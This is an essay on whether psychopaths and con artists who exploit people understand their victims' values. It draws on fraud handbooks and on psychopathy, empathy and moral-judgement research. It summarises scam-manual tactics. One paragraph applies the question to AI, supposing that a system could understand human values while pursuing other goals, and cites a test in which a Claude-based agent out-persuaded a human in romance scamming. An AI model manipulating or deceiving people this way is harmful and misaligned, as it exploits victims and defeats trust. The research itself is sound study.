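# Psychopaths, Con Artists and AI: Does Reading People for Gain Require Understanding Their Values?

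## What could psychopaths and con artists tell us about understanding values?

Strategic people-reading means working out what others think, feel or want in order to get something from them. Everybody does some of it, in job interviews and on first dates. Con artists make their living from it, and psychologists have long described people with psychopathic personalities as charming, manipulative and largely indifferent to those they use. It is a question for both psychology and philosophy whether such people know only what their victims will do, or also understand what their victims value, and why, but don't care.

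Scammers can read their victims quite deliberately. *A scammer's guide* (McPherson, Huang and Levine, 2025), a Reuters report, describes a nine-page Chinese handbook that police in the Philippines found in an online fraud gang's compound. It sets out a seven-day plan for starting a false romance with a woman and steering her into a fake crude-oil investment. Its writers sort victims by temperament and history. They advise the scammer to tease a woman who keeps people at a distance, undermine her slightly and then sweet-talk her. For a woman who had a rough upbringing and lacks confidence, they recommend clear directions and the daily encouragement she may have missed as a child. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had used the handbook, but Beth Hyland, who lost $26,000 to a man she knew as "Richard", recognised some of its tactics. She was 52 and dating online for the first time after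 a divorce, and he drew her in with compliments and talk about spirituality. She told the reporters that he "knew how to move fast without suffocating me", and they were engaged within weeks.

Whoever "Richard" was, he got something right about Hyland. It is much less clear how much he got right, or whether that counts as understanding what she valued.

### Predicting, understanding and caring

Ordinary talk of "knowing" a person doesn't distinguish between predicting what they will do, understanding what they value and caring about them, though these can occur separately. Prediction requires only a regular pattern. A shopkeeper who has noticed that a customer buys rye bread every Friday can have a loaf ready without knowing whether she likes the taste or is feeding a sick mother. To understand what she values, he would have to know what the bread is for. Caring about her depends on his motives,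 and means that it matters to him whether she gets what she values. Caring doesn't guarantee understanding, since many devoted sons still buy their mothers the wrong presents.

"Understanding someone's values" can itself mean a lot or a little, so it helps to divide it into levels:

1. Predicting someone's choices in familiar settings.
2. Knowing which appeals and threats move them.
3. Knowing what they value for its own sake and how they rank it, including in unfamiliar cases.
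4. Grasping why it matters to them well enough to extend it as they would.

Ruth is an invented example of a mark, the con artist's word for an intended victim. She is a 63-year-old widow with some savings and a grandson, Daniel, who is training as an electrician. A con man posing as an investment adviser has been writing to her for a month.

By now he knows that she answers messages after nine in the evening, pays bills the day they arrive and never buys on credit. This is level 1, and he could have learned most of it from her bank records. His predictions will hold as long as her life goes on as usual.

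Then he tries out some pitches. Talk of high returns gets a polite reply the next day, while a question about Daniel gets one in ten minutes. When he wonders aloud whether she might one day become a burden on her daughter, she asks how soon she could start investing. He has reached level 2 and found the pitch he wanted, which is about paying for Daniel's training and plays on her fear of becoming dependent. To get this far, he need only know which phrases get which replies, and he could have learned that by trial and error.

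Suppose Daniel now wants to drop his course and crew on a fishing boat. Ruth would help him, because she values his independence for its own sake and the course mattered to her as a way to achieve it. The con man, going by what has worked so far, would expect her to pay for the course but not the boat. She ranks honest dealing higher still, so if she learned that her profits were taken from other pensioners, she would withdraw the money, even if that meant less help for her grandson. Someone who knows all this has reached level 3 and can predict her choices correctly in situations that are new to both of them.

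Level 4 requires more. An employer offers to pay for Daniel's whole training if he signs on for ten years. He would earn his own wage and owe nobody any money, but we can't work out from a ranked list of Ruth's values whether she would count that as independence. Ruth would hate the offer. She grew up in a house where an uncle had paid off her father's debts and decided everything from then on, and to her independence means being able to say no to somebody. A person who understands that can apply the value to things she has never thought about and reach the conclusions she would have reached.

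The line between levels 3 and 4 is blurry, and real people are less tidy than Ruth. Still, the con man clearly needs level 2, and it isn't obvious that he ever needs more. In a long con, some of level 3 might help him, if only to avoid a pitch that would offend her honesty. None of the levels is defined to include caring, so in principle he could reach level 4 and still empty her account. Philosophers dispute whether a real mind could do that.

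### People who care little

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits, present to varying degrees, that includes callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsive or antisocial conduct. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the classic description in 1941 and stressed his patients' outward normality, which he called a "mask of sanity". *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021) quotes his observation that such a person makes a show of appreciation mostly when he feels it will further some aim of his own.

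Researchers usually measure psychopathy in prisoners with psychologist Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items at 0, 1 or 2, for a total of 0 to 40. A common cut-off for psychopathy is 30. The items fall under two factors (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023, *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*). The interpersonal/affective factor includes manipulation, pathological lying, callousness and shallow feeling. The lifestyle/antisocial factor covers irresponsibility, impulsiveness, poor self-control and crime.

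This division matters for the study of manipulators because the interpersonal/affective factor is the one that describes them. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) counts eight items under it and ten under the lifestyle/antisocial factor, leaving two outside both. A charming, remorseless liar who leads an orderly life and has never been in trouble could score 16 points for his charm, lies and callousness and at most 4 from the two leftover items. A total of 20 would place him in the group that Radecki and colleagues label low in psychopathy. Skeem and Cooke, cited by Song and colleagues, raise a related objection to the PCL-R. They argue that criminal conduct is better seen as a consequence of psychopathic personality than as part of it. Whether or not they are right, a high PCL-R score does not specifically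 identify skilled manipulators.

Such people are supposed to lack empathy, a term that covers several things. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what another person thinks or feels. It overlaps heavily with theory of mind, the ability to work out other people's beliefs, intentions and feelings. Chang and colleagues give everyday examples, such as realising that a friend is sad not to have received an invitation you were pleased to get, or that a colleague who skipped the staff meeting does not know about the new procedure. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feelings, such as distress at their distress.

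Radecki and colleagues add empathic concern, meaning concern for the other person's well-being, and complain that researchers often lump it together with affective empathy. The complaint seems fair, since a man can find someone's crying unbearable and deal with it by leaving the room. "Caring", in the sense that matters for Ruth, is closer to concern than to shared feeling. In their sample of 804 imprisoned men, the 178 who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R reported less empathic concern than the 289 who scored 20 or less, and the gap remained when the researchers controlled for how readily the men said they took other people's point of view. These are self-ratings from a group not known for honesty, and they show lower concern on average, not a complete lack of it.

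Outside prisons, psychologists mostly study the dark triad: psychopathy, Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation) and narcissism (grandiosity and a sense of entitlement), measured as traits in the general population. Paulhus and Williams (2002), in *The Dark Triad of personality*, gave questionnaires for all three to 245 students. The scores correlated at between .25 and .50, so the traits overlap but are distinct. The Machiavellian sounds most like a con artist, but agreeing with cynical statements adapted from Machiavelli is very different from defrauding someone. Paulhus Lab's *Dark Personalities* lists a later addition, the sadistic personality, which combines the same callousness with a desire to hurt people. Sadists complicate any simple contrast between caring and indifference, because they care a good deal about what their victims feel but want them to suffer.

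Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on who counts as a psychopath. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated a prevalence of 4.5%, but the individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%. Prevalence averaged 1.2% in studies that used a version of the PCL-R and 5.4% in studies that used other instruments, mostly questionnaires. Samples from companies and other organisations had the highest prevalence, 12.9%, but included only 668 people. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions to personality questionnaires from 682 Spaniards and estimated the prevalence of clinical-level psychopathy at about 0.55%. For psychopathy at that level, about 1% seems a reasonable working figure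 for the general population.

The share is far higher among prisoners. The 2021 review reports 15.7% of men and 10.3% of women in the PCL-R manual's North American samples, and 27.8% of homicide offenders in a separate pooled analysis. These figures also depend on the cut-off score, and European researchers often use 25. In *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, a pilot study of 35 men, one man scored at least 30 and four more scored at least 25.

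### The argument

A popular line of thought leads from these people to a general claim about minds. It has three premises:

1. Some manipulators succeed in exploiting people while caring little about them.
2. Exploiting people successfully requires knowing what they value.
3. Any capable agent that has to deal with people will acquire the knowledge that success with them requires.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that an agent can know what people value without caring about them. If premise 3 is also true, any capable agent that deals with people will learn what they value, whatever its own motives.

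Premise 2 is close to common wisdom about con artists. The New Republic's *Truly American Hustle* credits them with an almost supernatural ability to read people, and cites Maria Konnikova's book *The Confidence Game* for the view that they succeed by understanding what their victims need. As The Marginalian (2016) presents her account, the con artist begins by asking who the victim is, what he wants and how to play on that desire. But a good answer to those questions may amount to no more than level 2. The argument is valid only if "knowing what they value" means the same thing throughout, and it is tempting to defend premise 2 at level 2 and then read the conclusion at level 3 or 4.

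People who work on AI safety care about this argument because premise 3 covers machines. An AI system that sells, negotiates or gives advice has to model the people it deals with, and its developers can only imperfectly give it the motives they want. If the argument holds at the higher levels, a system could understand human values thoroughly while pursuing something else, and its fluency about ethics would be weak evidence of good intentions. A more hopeful reading is that understanding comes with general ability, so developers can concentrate on motivation. If the argument holds only at level 2, an uncaring system might be very persuasive but have a poor idea of what people would want in a new situation. AI systems can already be persuasive. *AI Chatbots Are Now Better Than Humans at Romance Scams* (Park, 2026) reports a study in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude won more trust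 than a trained human over a week of texting.

Each premise can be tested against evidence. Premise 1, that some manipulators succeed while caring little, would be weaker if callous people turned out to be bad at manipulation, or if successful manipulators turned out to care after all. The frauds clearly succeed. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) cites an estimate of $75.3 billion since January 2020 for scams of the kind that caught Hyland. It is harder to know what individual scammers feel. According to McPherson and colleagues, many are victims of human trafficking whom gangs force to work in the compounds. A trafficked worker may feel terrible about the woman he is writing to and rob her out of fear, in which case his success is no evidence of what uncaring minds can know. Research on prisoners has a different weakness, because it studies manipulators whose schemes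 may well have failed. Still, premise 1 requires only some genuine cases, and it would be surprising if there were none.

Premise 2 looks more vulnerable. It would fail if crude methods worked about as well as insight, for example if sending everybody the same script brought in as much money as careful tailoring. Some of the handbooks' advice suggests that crude methods may be enough. A second manual from the Philippine raids tells scammers to drop a target who is still slow to respond at the end of the third day, and a gang that discards the unresponsive may not need to know much about those who remain. Asyalı and colleagues analysed 26 such manuals and concluded that the tactics exploit tendencies all humans share, such as the need for social connection. A scammer who exploits a shared need does not have to find out what Ruth in particular values. The best evidence for premise 2 would show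 that manipulators who can predict their victims' choices in unfamiliar cases also take more from them.

Premise 3 would lose most of its force if agents learned about people only as far as it benefited them, and stopping at level 2 usually served them best. It would also fail if the higher levels depended on feeling, so that an agent without concern for others could not reach them, however intelligent it was. Evidence of such a limit in humans would have to come from people who have the intelligence and the motive to read others but still misread them. Song and colleagues pooled 42 studies and found that people with more psychopathic traits did worse on theory-of-mind tasks, contrary to the picture of the psychopath as a cold but brilliant mind-reader.

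## How well do psychopaths read other minds?

Many psychologists have held that psychopaths understand other people well enough (cognitive empathy) and are impaired only in feeling with them (affective empathy). The psychologist James Blair has defended a version of this view. According to Song and colleagues' summary, he argues that psychopathic people have trouble feeling what others feel, and so fail to learn the link between hurting someone and that person's distress, but are fairly competent at working out what others think. The view is appealing because psychopaths lie and manipulate a good deal, and it is hard to deceive someone without some idea of what they already believe.

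Song and colleagues' pooled results show that people with more psychopathic traits do worse on theory-of-mind tests. This contradicts the claim that psychopaths' understanding of other minds is intact, but how strongly depends on how much worse they do.

### The size of the deficit

Song and colleagues combined 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants in total. In every study, participants took a test with right and wrong answers, and researchers compared their scores with a measure of psychopathic traits. The pooled correlation was −0.126, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that more psychopathy always goes with a lower score.

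For two groups of equal size, one psychopathic and one not, this correlation is equivalent to a standardised difference of about −0.25, using the formula *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²). The average psychopathic person would therefore score a quarter of a standard deviation below the average non-psychopathic person. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve and we draw one person at random from each, the non-psychopathic person will do better in about 57% of pairs, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. So there is a deficit, but it would be a poor guide to any individual, and many psychopathic people must read minds better than the average person. Earlier reviews found much larger impairments in schizophrenia, with correlations of about 0.5, and a somewhat larger one in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, at 0.21.

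Song and colleagues also split the studies in several ways:

| Studies included | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.126 | −0.168 to −0.083 |
| Prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions | −0.107 | −0.237 to 0.023 |
| General population | −0.170 | −0.218 to −0.123 |
| Psychopathy rated by clinicians | −0.123 | −0.213 to −0.034 |
| Tests about thoughts and beliefs | −0.146 | −0.236 to −0.056 |
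| Tests about feelings | −0.118 | −0.163 to −0.071 |

For prisons and other institutions, where one would expect to find the most psychopathic people, the interval includes both zero and a deficit nearly twice the pooled figure. The difference between institutions and the general population could easily be chance, and the studies that relied on clinicians' ratings do show a deficit, so the interval doesn't establish that psychopathic prisoners are unimpaired. But the overall result depends heavily on ordinary people filling in questionnaires. The five largest studies all recruited from the general population and supply just over half of all the participants.

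Most of the other studies were too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. Their median statistical power was about 22%, so a typical study had roughly a one in five chance of detecting the pooled effect. A study needs about 388 participants to have an 80% chance, and only those five had that many. This probably explains some of the popularity of the "intact" view. A researcher who compares 25 psychopathic prisoners with 25 others will usually find no significant difference even if a small one exists, and may be tempted to report that as normal ability.

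Some researchers have tried to defend the view by arguing that psychopathic people are good at inferring what others know and believe, but bad at inferring what they feel. Song and colleagues found no sign of this division. The correlation was slightly stronger for tests about thoughts than for tests about feelings, though again the difference could be due to chance. They admit that many of the tests mix several skills, which might hide a real division.

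The interpersonal/affective traits of psychopathy, which include manipulation and callousness, went with a slightly larger deficit than the lifestyle/antisocial ones (−0.130 against −0.112). The difference is statistically significant but tiny. PsyPost describes research with a different pattern, in which callousness went with weak affective empathy and only antisocial traits went with weak cognitive empathy. Neither result suggests that charming, callous people are better at reading minds. Gillespie and Abu-Akel did find an advantage, which they report in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*. Among 92 healthy young adults, those who scored higher for meanness made fewer mistakes about the characters in a film. But the researchers acknowledge that the sample's average meanness scores were unusually high, and one small study of mostly female participants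 can't outweigh the pooled evidence.

Campos and colleagues (2022) compared understanding with feeling in another meta-analysis, which covered both psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder. They found a deficit of 0.22 standard deviations in cognitive empathy and 0.40 in affective empathy. The cognitive figure is close to the 0.25 from Song and colleagues. The affective figure means that the less psychopathic person would show more affective empathy in about 61% of pairs. The common claim is right that feeling suffers more than understanding, but it exaggerates the contrast, because understanding is also slightly impaired and much of the feeling remains.

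A review of 66 studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist even questions whether they establish an empathy deficit. If that criticism holds, many high scorers may care about people roughly as much as other prisoners do, which would make them poor examples of minds that understand others without caring about them. Radecki and colleagues did find less empathic concern among high scorers, but only in self-ratings.

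### Faces, stories and values

Averages across 42 studies also hide differences between the tasks participants did. The most popular test, used in 14 of the studies, was Reading the Mind in the Eyes. Participants look at photographs of the area around people's eyes and pick the word that best describes each person's state of mind. Critics object that this measures the ability to label expressions more than the ability to think about minds. Song and colleagues therefore separately analyzed tests that meet a stricter definition, which requires participants to think about someone's mental state and distinguish it from their own. The deficit was about the same size, at −0.112.

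They left out studies of basic facial expressions because they considered recognising an emotion and working out a state of mind to be distinct abilities. In 2012, Dawel and colleagues pooled studies of emotion recognition and found that people with more psychopathic traits were worse at it, mostly when judging faces, and that the difficulty extended beyond fear and sadness. This doesn't fit the image of a predator who notices every flicker of doubt. But difficulty reading faces would not necessarily hinder a predator like the man who writes to Ruth, the widow with the savings, since he never sees her face.

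Brook and Kosson (2013) used a test closer to what a manipulator has to do. They showed 103 male offenders videos of people describing emotional events from their own lives and asked them what the speakers had felt. Offenders with higher PCL-R scores were less accurate. This skill, called empathic accuracy, draws on words, tone and context as well as expressions. Oddly, Song and colleagues classed the test among those that fail the stricter definition, which shows how hard the definition is to apply.

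In *Psychopathy is associated with fear-specific reductions in neural activity during affective perspective-taking* (2020), Deming, Dargis and colleagues showed 94 male prisoners pictures of two people interacting, for example one scolding or consoling the other. A shape covered one person's face, and the prisoners had to choose which of two emotional faces belonged behind it. They averaged 73% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Those with higher PCL-R scores did worse when the hidden emotion was fear, happiness or sadness. Low intelligence doesn't explain this, because IQ and PCL-R scores were unrelated in the sample.

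The researchers had predicted that anger recognition would be spared, and it was, but everybody found the anger pictures hard. The average score was 59%, which left little room for a difference to show. Another weakness is that the answers were faces, so a prisoner who understood that the scolded child was frightened could still have picked the wrong expression. Dawel's result suggests this could have happened.

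In all of these tests, participants judge what somebody is thinking or feeling at the moment. This is useful at level 2, where the manipulator needs to know which appeals and threats move a person. If the con man mentions nursing homes and can tell that Ruth is frightened, he knows to return to the subject. In some story tests, participants must also predict what a character will do next, which belongs to level 1.

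None of them goes much further. The film test that Gillespie and Abu-Akel used is one of the richest. Participants watch four friends at a dinner party, with flirting, irony and misunderstandings, and answer 45 questions about what the friends think, feel and intend. Someone could answer all of them correctly without knowing which of the four would give up a career for a sick brother. To test level 3, researchers would have to let participants get to know a person and then ask them to predict her choices in situations new to both her and them. For level 4, they would have to ask participants how she would apply something she valued to a case that her stated preferences didn't settle, and check the answers with her. Tests of moral judgement come closer to values, but they mostly measure the participant's own view of right and wrong.

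Neither a low score nor a normal one therefore shows whether psychopathic people can know what somebody values. The scores are still indirectly relevant, because people learn somebody's values largely from her reactions, and an observer who misreads fear and sadness slightly more often than others do has slightly worse evidence. A half-hour test can't show how much this matters over a month of daily messages, when he has plenty of chances to correct his mistakes.

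### Ability and habit

In these studies, the experimenter prompts people to think about somebody's mind by asking a question about it. People rarely get such a prompt in ordinary life. A man who can tell how others feel when he tries may seldom try, and so may not notice that the woman beside him at a bus stop is close to tears.

In much of the older research on emotion in psychopathy, researchers showed people upsetting pictures without giving them a task and recorded how their bodies or brains reacted. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that a weak reaction under those conditions shows that psychopathic people do not respond normally, but doesn't show whether they could. They may have paid less attention to the emotional part of the picture, or had no motive to respond.

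The best-known attempt to separate the two for theory of mind is an experiment by Drayton and colleagues (2018) with 106 male prisoners. They used the dot perspective task, a computer test that the psychologist Dana Samson and colleagues introduced in 2010. Gardner and Thorn (2024) describe the original version in *Submentalising*. On each trial, the participant sees a prompt, "YOU" or "SHE", then a number, and then a picture of a room with dots on the walls. A human figure, the avatar, stands in the middle of the room facing one of the side walls. The participant presses a key to say whether the number matches how many dots are visible from the viewpoint in the prompt.

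Suppose there is one dot in front of the avatar and one behind her, so the participant sees two dots and the avatar sees only one. When the prompt is "SHE", people answer more slowly than they do when both viewpoints give the same answer, because their own view interferes. More surprisingly, they are also about 50 milliseconds slower when the prompt is "YOU", even though the avatar's view is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists call this altercentric interference, meaning interference from the other's viewpoint. Those who take it as evidence of mind-reading say that people work out what the avatar sees without meaning to and then have to set it aside.

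Drayton and colleagues found that more psychopathic prisoners could take an avatar's view when asked to, and that their own view interfered about as much as it did for other prisoners. But when they answered from their own view, the avatar's view did not slow them in the usual way. Prisoners who showed less interference from the avatar's view also tended to have more assault charges.

Arielle Baskin-Sommers, a psychologist on the team, concluded that psychopaths seem able to consider other people's thoughts but do so only when it serves a specific goal, according to Medical Xpress (2018). *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and callous traits, uses the same interpretation to explain how someone might have the ability to understand others but not use it. This would suit the manipulator, who could work out what Ruth believes when he writes to her and not think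 about her otherwise.

The missing interference is an advantage in the experiment, since participants asked about their own view are supposed to ignore anyone else's. It looks like a defect only if we assume that the same habit operates outside the laboratory, where other people's views are often relevant and nothing prompts participants to consider them. The link with assault charges gives that assumption only a little support. Impulsive men are charged with assault for many reasons, and a correlation cannot show that failing to consider the victim's view was one of them.

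*Rational, emotional, or both?* draws the contrast more broadly, describing psychopathic people as performing about as well as others on tasks that explicitly require taking another person's perspective, and considerably worse on tasks that don't. This overstates their abilities. In nearly all the tests that Song and colleagues pooled, participants answered explicit questions, and those with more psychopathic traits still did a little worse.

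Differences in effort could reconcile the two findings. A prisoner who gains nothing by identifying a stranger's mood may answer carelessly, and slightly less effort across thousands of participants could look like slightly less ability. If that is the explanation, paying people for correct answers should shrink the gap. Deming and colleagues offered prisoners money for good performance in the second half of their experiment, but their main analysis combined the paid and unpaid halves. Comparing the two halves would be more useful here than another brain scan.

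### Does the dots task measure mind-reading?

The argument that psychopaths have an ability they don't use depends on the dots task, and many psychologists doubt that the task involves reading minds at all. The avatar's head and body point the way she faces, which may simply draw the participant's attention to that side of the room. This helps if all the dots are there, but if some are behind her, the participant takes longer to find them. On this account, people slow down because they looked in the wrong place, without considering what the avatar sees.

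A good deal of evidence supports this. Several teams replaced the avatar with an arrow and got similar delays, and another got them with a desk fan, although neither object can see. Other experimenters kept the avatar but blocked her view with a barrier or gave her opaque goggles. If people are tracking what she sees, the effect should disappear. It did in some of these experiments and persisted in others.

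Gardner and Thorn tried to remove the pull on attention by reversing the order of the pictures, so that participants saw the room first and the number afterwards. When participants had to respond, they were looking at a digit in the middle of the screen, with nothing to draw their attention left or right. If people automatically compute the avatar's view, they should still have it in mind, and it should still slow them down.

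Participants who did the task in the original order were 83 milliseconds slower when the avatar saw a different number of dots than they did. Those who did it in the reversed order showed no delay. Gardner and Thorn estimate that attention accounts for about 92% of the original effect on response times. In the reversed task, people still made more errors when the two views differed, but arrows also produced those errors. Gardner and Thorn attribute the errors to the effort of switching between viewpoints, since they depended on participants having to answer from both during the experiment.

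They name psychopathy among the conditions that researchers have studied with the task, and say the results may have been misread. They did not test psychopathic people, so Drayton's finding stands, but its likely meaning changes. It may show that psychopathic prisoners are less easily distracted by a pointing figure while they concentrate on something else, which would fit older research that traces psychopathy to unusual habits of attention. The obvious check is to give psychopathic prisoners the same task with arrows. If the arrows also failed to slow them, we would have learned very little from Drayton's experiment about how they think of other people.

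Even if the attention account is right, the result still matters for learning about others. People turn towards what interests or worries them, and following their gaze is one of the easiest ways to find out what that is. A man whose attention doesn't follow other people's would miss some of this, whether or not we call it mind-reading. This is a more modest conclusion than the one in the headlines.

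### Feeling when told to

Meffert and colleagues (2013) asked a similar question about affective empathy. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 controls while they watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. Meffert explains in TherapyToronto.ca's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* that participants first watched the clips as they would watch one of their favourite films, then watched them again with instructions to feel with one of the people. Finally, the experimenters touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to see which brain regions responded to the men's own experiences.

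When the psychopathic offenders watched without being asked to empathise, they showed less activity than the controls in regions that also responded to their own touch or pain. When they were asked to empathise, most of the difference disappeared. Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people are less inclined to share other people's feelings spontaneously but have a fairly normal capacity to do it on purpose.

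This is better evidence than the dots task for the gap between ability and habit, because the same men watched the same films under both instructions. But 18 men is a small sample, and activity in a brain region doesn't show what a man felt. A man told to empathise could raise activity in these regions by concentrating harder on the hands, recalling being slapped himself, or working out what he is supposed to feel.

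The results of *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013) don't fit so neatly. Decety, Chen and colleagues scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The prisoners looked at photographs of hands and feet in everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a drawer, and at similar photographs showing nothing painful. The researchers told them to imagine the situation happening to themselves before some blocks of pictures, and to someone else before others.

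When the highly psychopathic prisoners imagined their own pain, they responded strongly in the brain regions usually involved in pain and empathy for pain. In the anterior insula, which helps to register bodily feelings, they responded more than the prisoners with low scores. When they imagined somebody else's pain, they responded less than the low scorers, even though they had been told explicitly to think about another person. If psychopathic people only needed to be asked to empathize, one would have expected a more normal response.

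The difference in instructions may explain the conflict with Meffert's result. Meffert's participants were told to feel with someone, while Decety's were told to imagine an accident happening to an unspecified person, which a prisoner could do without emotion. Meffert's result may also be partly due to chance, since the sample was small. I would not rely much on the claim that psychopaths can switch empathy on and off until someone has compared the two instructions in the same people.

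Decety and colleagues also found more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, when highly psychopathic prisoners imagined others in pain. They suggest that these men might enjoy it. That would be an important exception to the view that psychopaths are indifferent to others' pain, but the region responds to many things besides pleasure, and the correlation with the interpersonal/affective traits was only 0.21. The researchers also had no reports from the prisoners that they found the pictures pleasant.

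Neither experiment tested whether the men knew what the people in the pictures would feel. Presumably they did, since knowing that getting caught in a drawer hurts doesn't require sympathy. Chang and colleagues describe two other studies in which psychopathic adults, or adolescents with similar traits, gave correct answers about other people's emotions while their brains responded unusually. In one of these, the researchers measured activity from the first sight of a cartoon to the final answer, so the difference may have come from the adolescents' reaction to the cartoon rather than from how they worked out the answer. Brain scans of this kind can suggest that a psychopathic person reaches his answer in a different way, but they can't show that the answer is worse.

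### What a selective mind-reader would miss

Despite these doubts, it is plausible that some people consider other minds mainly when they stand to gain from it. But they then have to decide whether a piece of information is useful before they know what it means. Suppose Ruth tells the con man about her uncle and her father's debts. He is listening for money, so when he hears that it was all spent forty years ago, he steers the conversation back to her savings. He has ignored the best available clue to how she would react to the employer's offer to pay for Daniel's training.

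He also sees an unrepresentative part of her life. Most of what he knows comes from conversations in which he is trying to get something, so he learns how Ruth responds to pressure, flattery and questions about Daniel. Her neighbour has watched her refuse lifts in the rain, insist on paying for a borrowed ladder and lose her temper with a doctor who spoke to her daughter instead of to her. A thief would have no interest in any one of these incidents, but together they show a lot about what independence means to her. The people who see them are mostly those who are around for no particular reason.

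He also has no reason to correct mistakes that don't affect the con. His pitch about course fees works even if he believes that Ruth cares about Daniel's career when she really cares about Daniel's independence. Once he has the money he stops watching her, so he never finds out whether the worst part for her was the loss itself or having to tell her daughter. A friend who had misjudged her would soon find out, because he would still be around. *Thinking about Others' Minds* reports a consistent suggestion from Drayton and colleagues that their results may reflect a way of avoiding the emotional consequences of harming people, or of not noticing their needs in the first place. Such ignorance is useful to someone who means to go on harming people.

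All this would tend to leave him at level 2, with some accidental knowledge of level 3, but it doesn't limit what he could learn. A long fraud can make nearly everything about the victim worth knowing, and a careful con man might take notes on the uncle. Some loving relatives are also incurious because they decided years ago what Ruth is like, so a person with a strong enough selfish reason to understand her could end up knowing her better than they do.

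The experiments so far can't show how often that happens, because a delay in counting dots is very different from a failure to understand a widow. A more direct test would have psychopathic and non-psychopathic participants spend several hours with a stranger. The experimenters would tell half of each group at the start that they could earn money by predicting the stranger's choices afterwards, and tell the other half only at the end. If psychopathic people have the ability but seldom use it, they should predict her choices about as well as the others when they know about the money in advance, and clearly worse when they don't.

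## Do psychopaths know what is wrong, and why?

Moral judgement is the best-studied test of whether psychopathic people understand values they don't act on. Most moral rules protect something people care about, such as their safety or property. Someone who understands the rule against hitting should therefore know something about what matters to the person he hits, even if that knowledge doesn't stop him.

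People can pass a test of moral knowledge in different ways. They can give the usual verdict, that hitting is wrong, because they have heard it many times. They can also give the usual reason, that hitting hurts people. Or they can take the victim's pain into account when they judge a new case. Psychopathic people do best at giving verdicts. They seem to do worst when the answer depends on what the victim experiences, but the studies that show this are small.

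### Hitting and talking in class

The classic test is the moral/conventional task, which psychologists first used with children. The experimenter describes some misbehaviour at school, such as a pupil hitting another or talking in class, and asks whether it is wrong, how serious it is and why. The key question is whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) reports that children as young as three answer that talking would then be fine but hitting would not. They can already distinguish acts that are wrong regardless of the rules from acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them.

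In 1995, Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic men in secure hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes his subjects as psychiatric patients legally classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder", so they were not typical prisoners. Only the non-psychopathic men drew the distinction. The psychopathic men also mentioned the victim's welfare much less often when they explained why an act was wrong. This fits Blair's theory that someone who doesn't feel other people's distress never learns what makes hurting them different from breaking a rule.

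Blair's psychopaths tended to say that even talking in class would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Someone who understood wrongness only as rule-breaking should have made the opposite mistake and said that hitting was fine once the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that the psychopaths wanted to look reformed and improve their chances of release. Levy points out that their answers could also mean that they regard every rule as a moral one.

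Another difficulty with Blair's explanation is that the non-psychopathic men were locked up too and had the same reason to look reformed, yet they drew the distinction. If the psychopaths were trying to make a good impression, they did it clumsily, because a man who condemns talking in class even when the teacher has no objection sounds peculiar. They had worked out that the experimenter would approve of condemning bad behaviour, which is knowledge at level 2, but not what a decent person would say about this case.

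Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that participants could not condemn everything. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of misdeeds, told them that exactly half were wrong regardless of any rule, and asked them to pick out which. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they performed, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. Levy reports that men with higher scores for the emotional component, which includes callousness, did worse.

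With a sample of 109, Aharoni and colleagues had only about a one in four chance of detecting a deficit as small as the one Song and colleagues found for mind-reading, but they would probably have detected a failure as complete as the one Blair reported. They concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

Levy thinks they changed more than the incentive. Blair had asked the men whether they themselves thought an act would be wrong if there were no rule against it. Offenders who are told that half the listed acts have already been classed as wrong only have to work out how most people would sort them. An anthropologist can do this for a culture whose taboos she doesn't share. Knowing that half the acts belong in each group also helps, and intelligent people can pick up the pattern from how others talk. In Levy's view, the offenders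 may have known a good deal about morality without believing any of it.

This is a convincing objection to the claim that psychopaths hold ordinary moral beliefs. But the altered task is more relevant to strategic people-reading. The con man who writes to Ruth needs to know that she believes robbing pensioners is wrong, so that he can hide where her profits come from, but he doesn't need to believe it himself. The result suggests that highly psychopathic men know this sort of thing about other people's beliefs about as well as other prisoners do.

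Psychopaths may know which acts are wrong better than they know why. Levy cites a study of young people in which those high in psychopathy could tell moral from conventional offences, but couldn't reliably use the test of whether permission would make the act acceptable. Someone who has learned only which acts are wrong will judge those acts well but struggle with unfamiliar ones.

The distinction between moral and conventional offences is also less clear than the schoolroom examples suggest. Researchers assumed that moral offences are more serious than conventional ones, that they harm a victim and that nobody in authority can permit them. Levy gives examples where these features don't occur together. Pinching someone hurts, but is less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. A boxer can give his opponent permission to punch him. An adult who gives unusual answers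 may have noticed such complications, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from twenty men.

### Would you push him?

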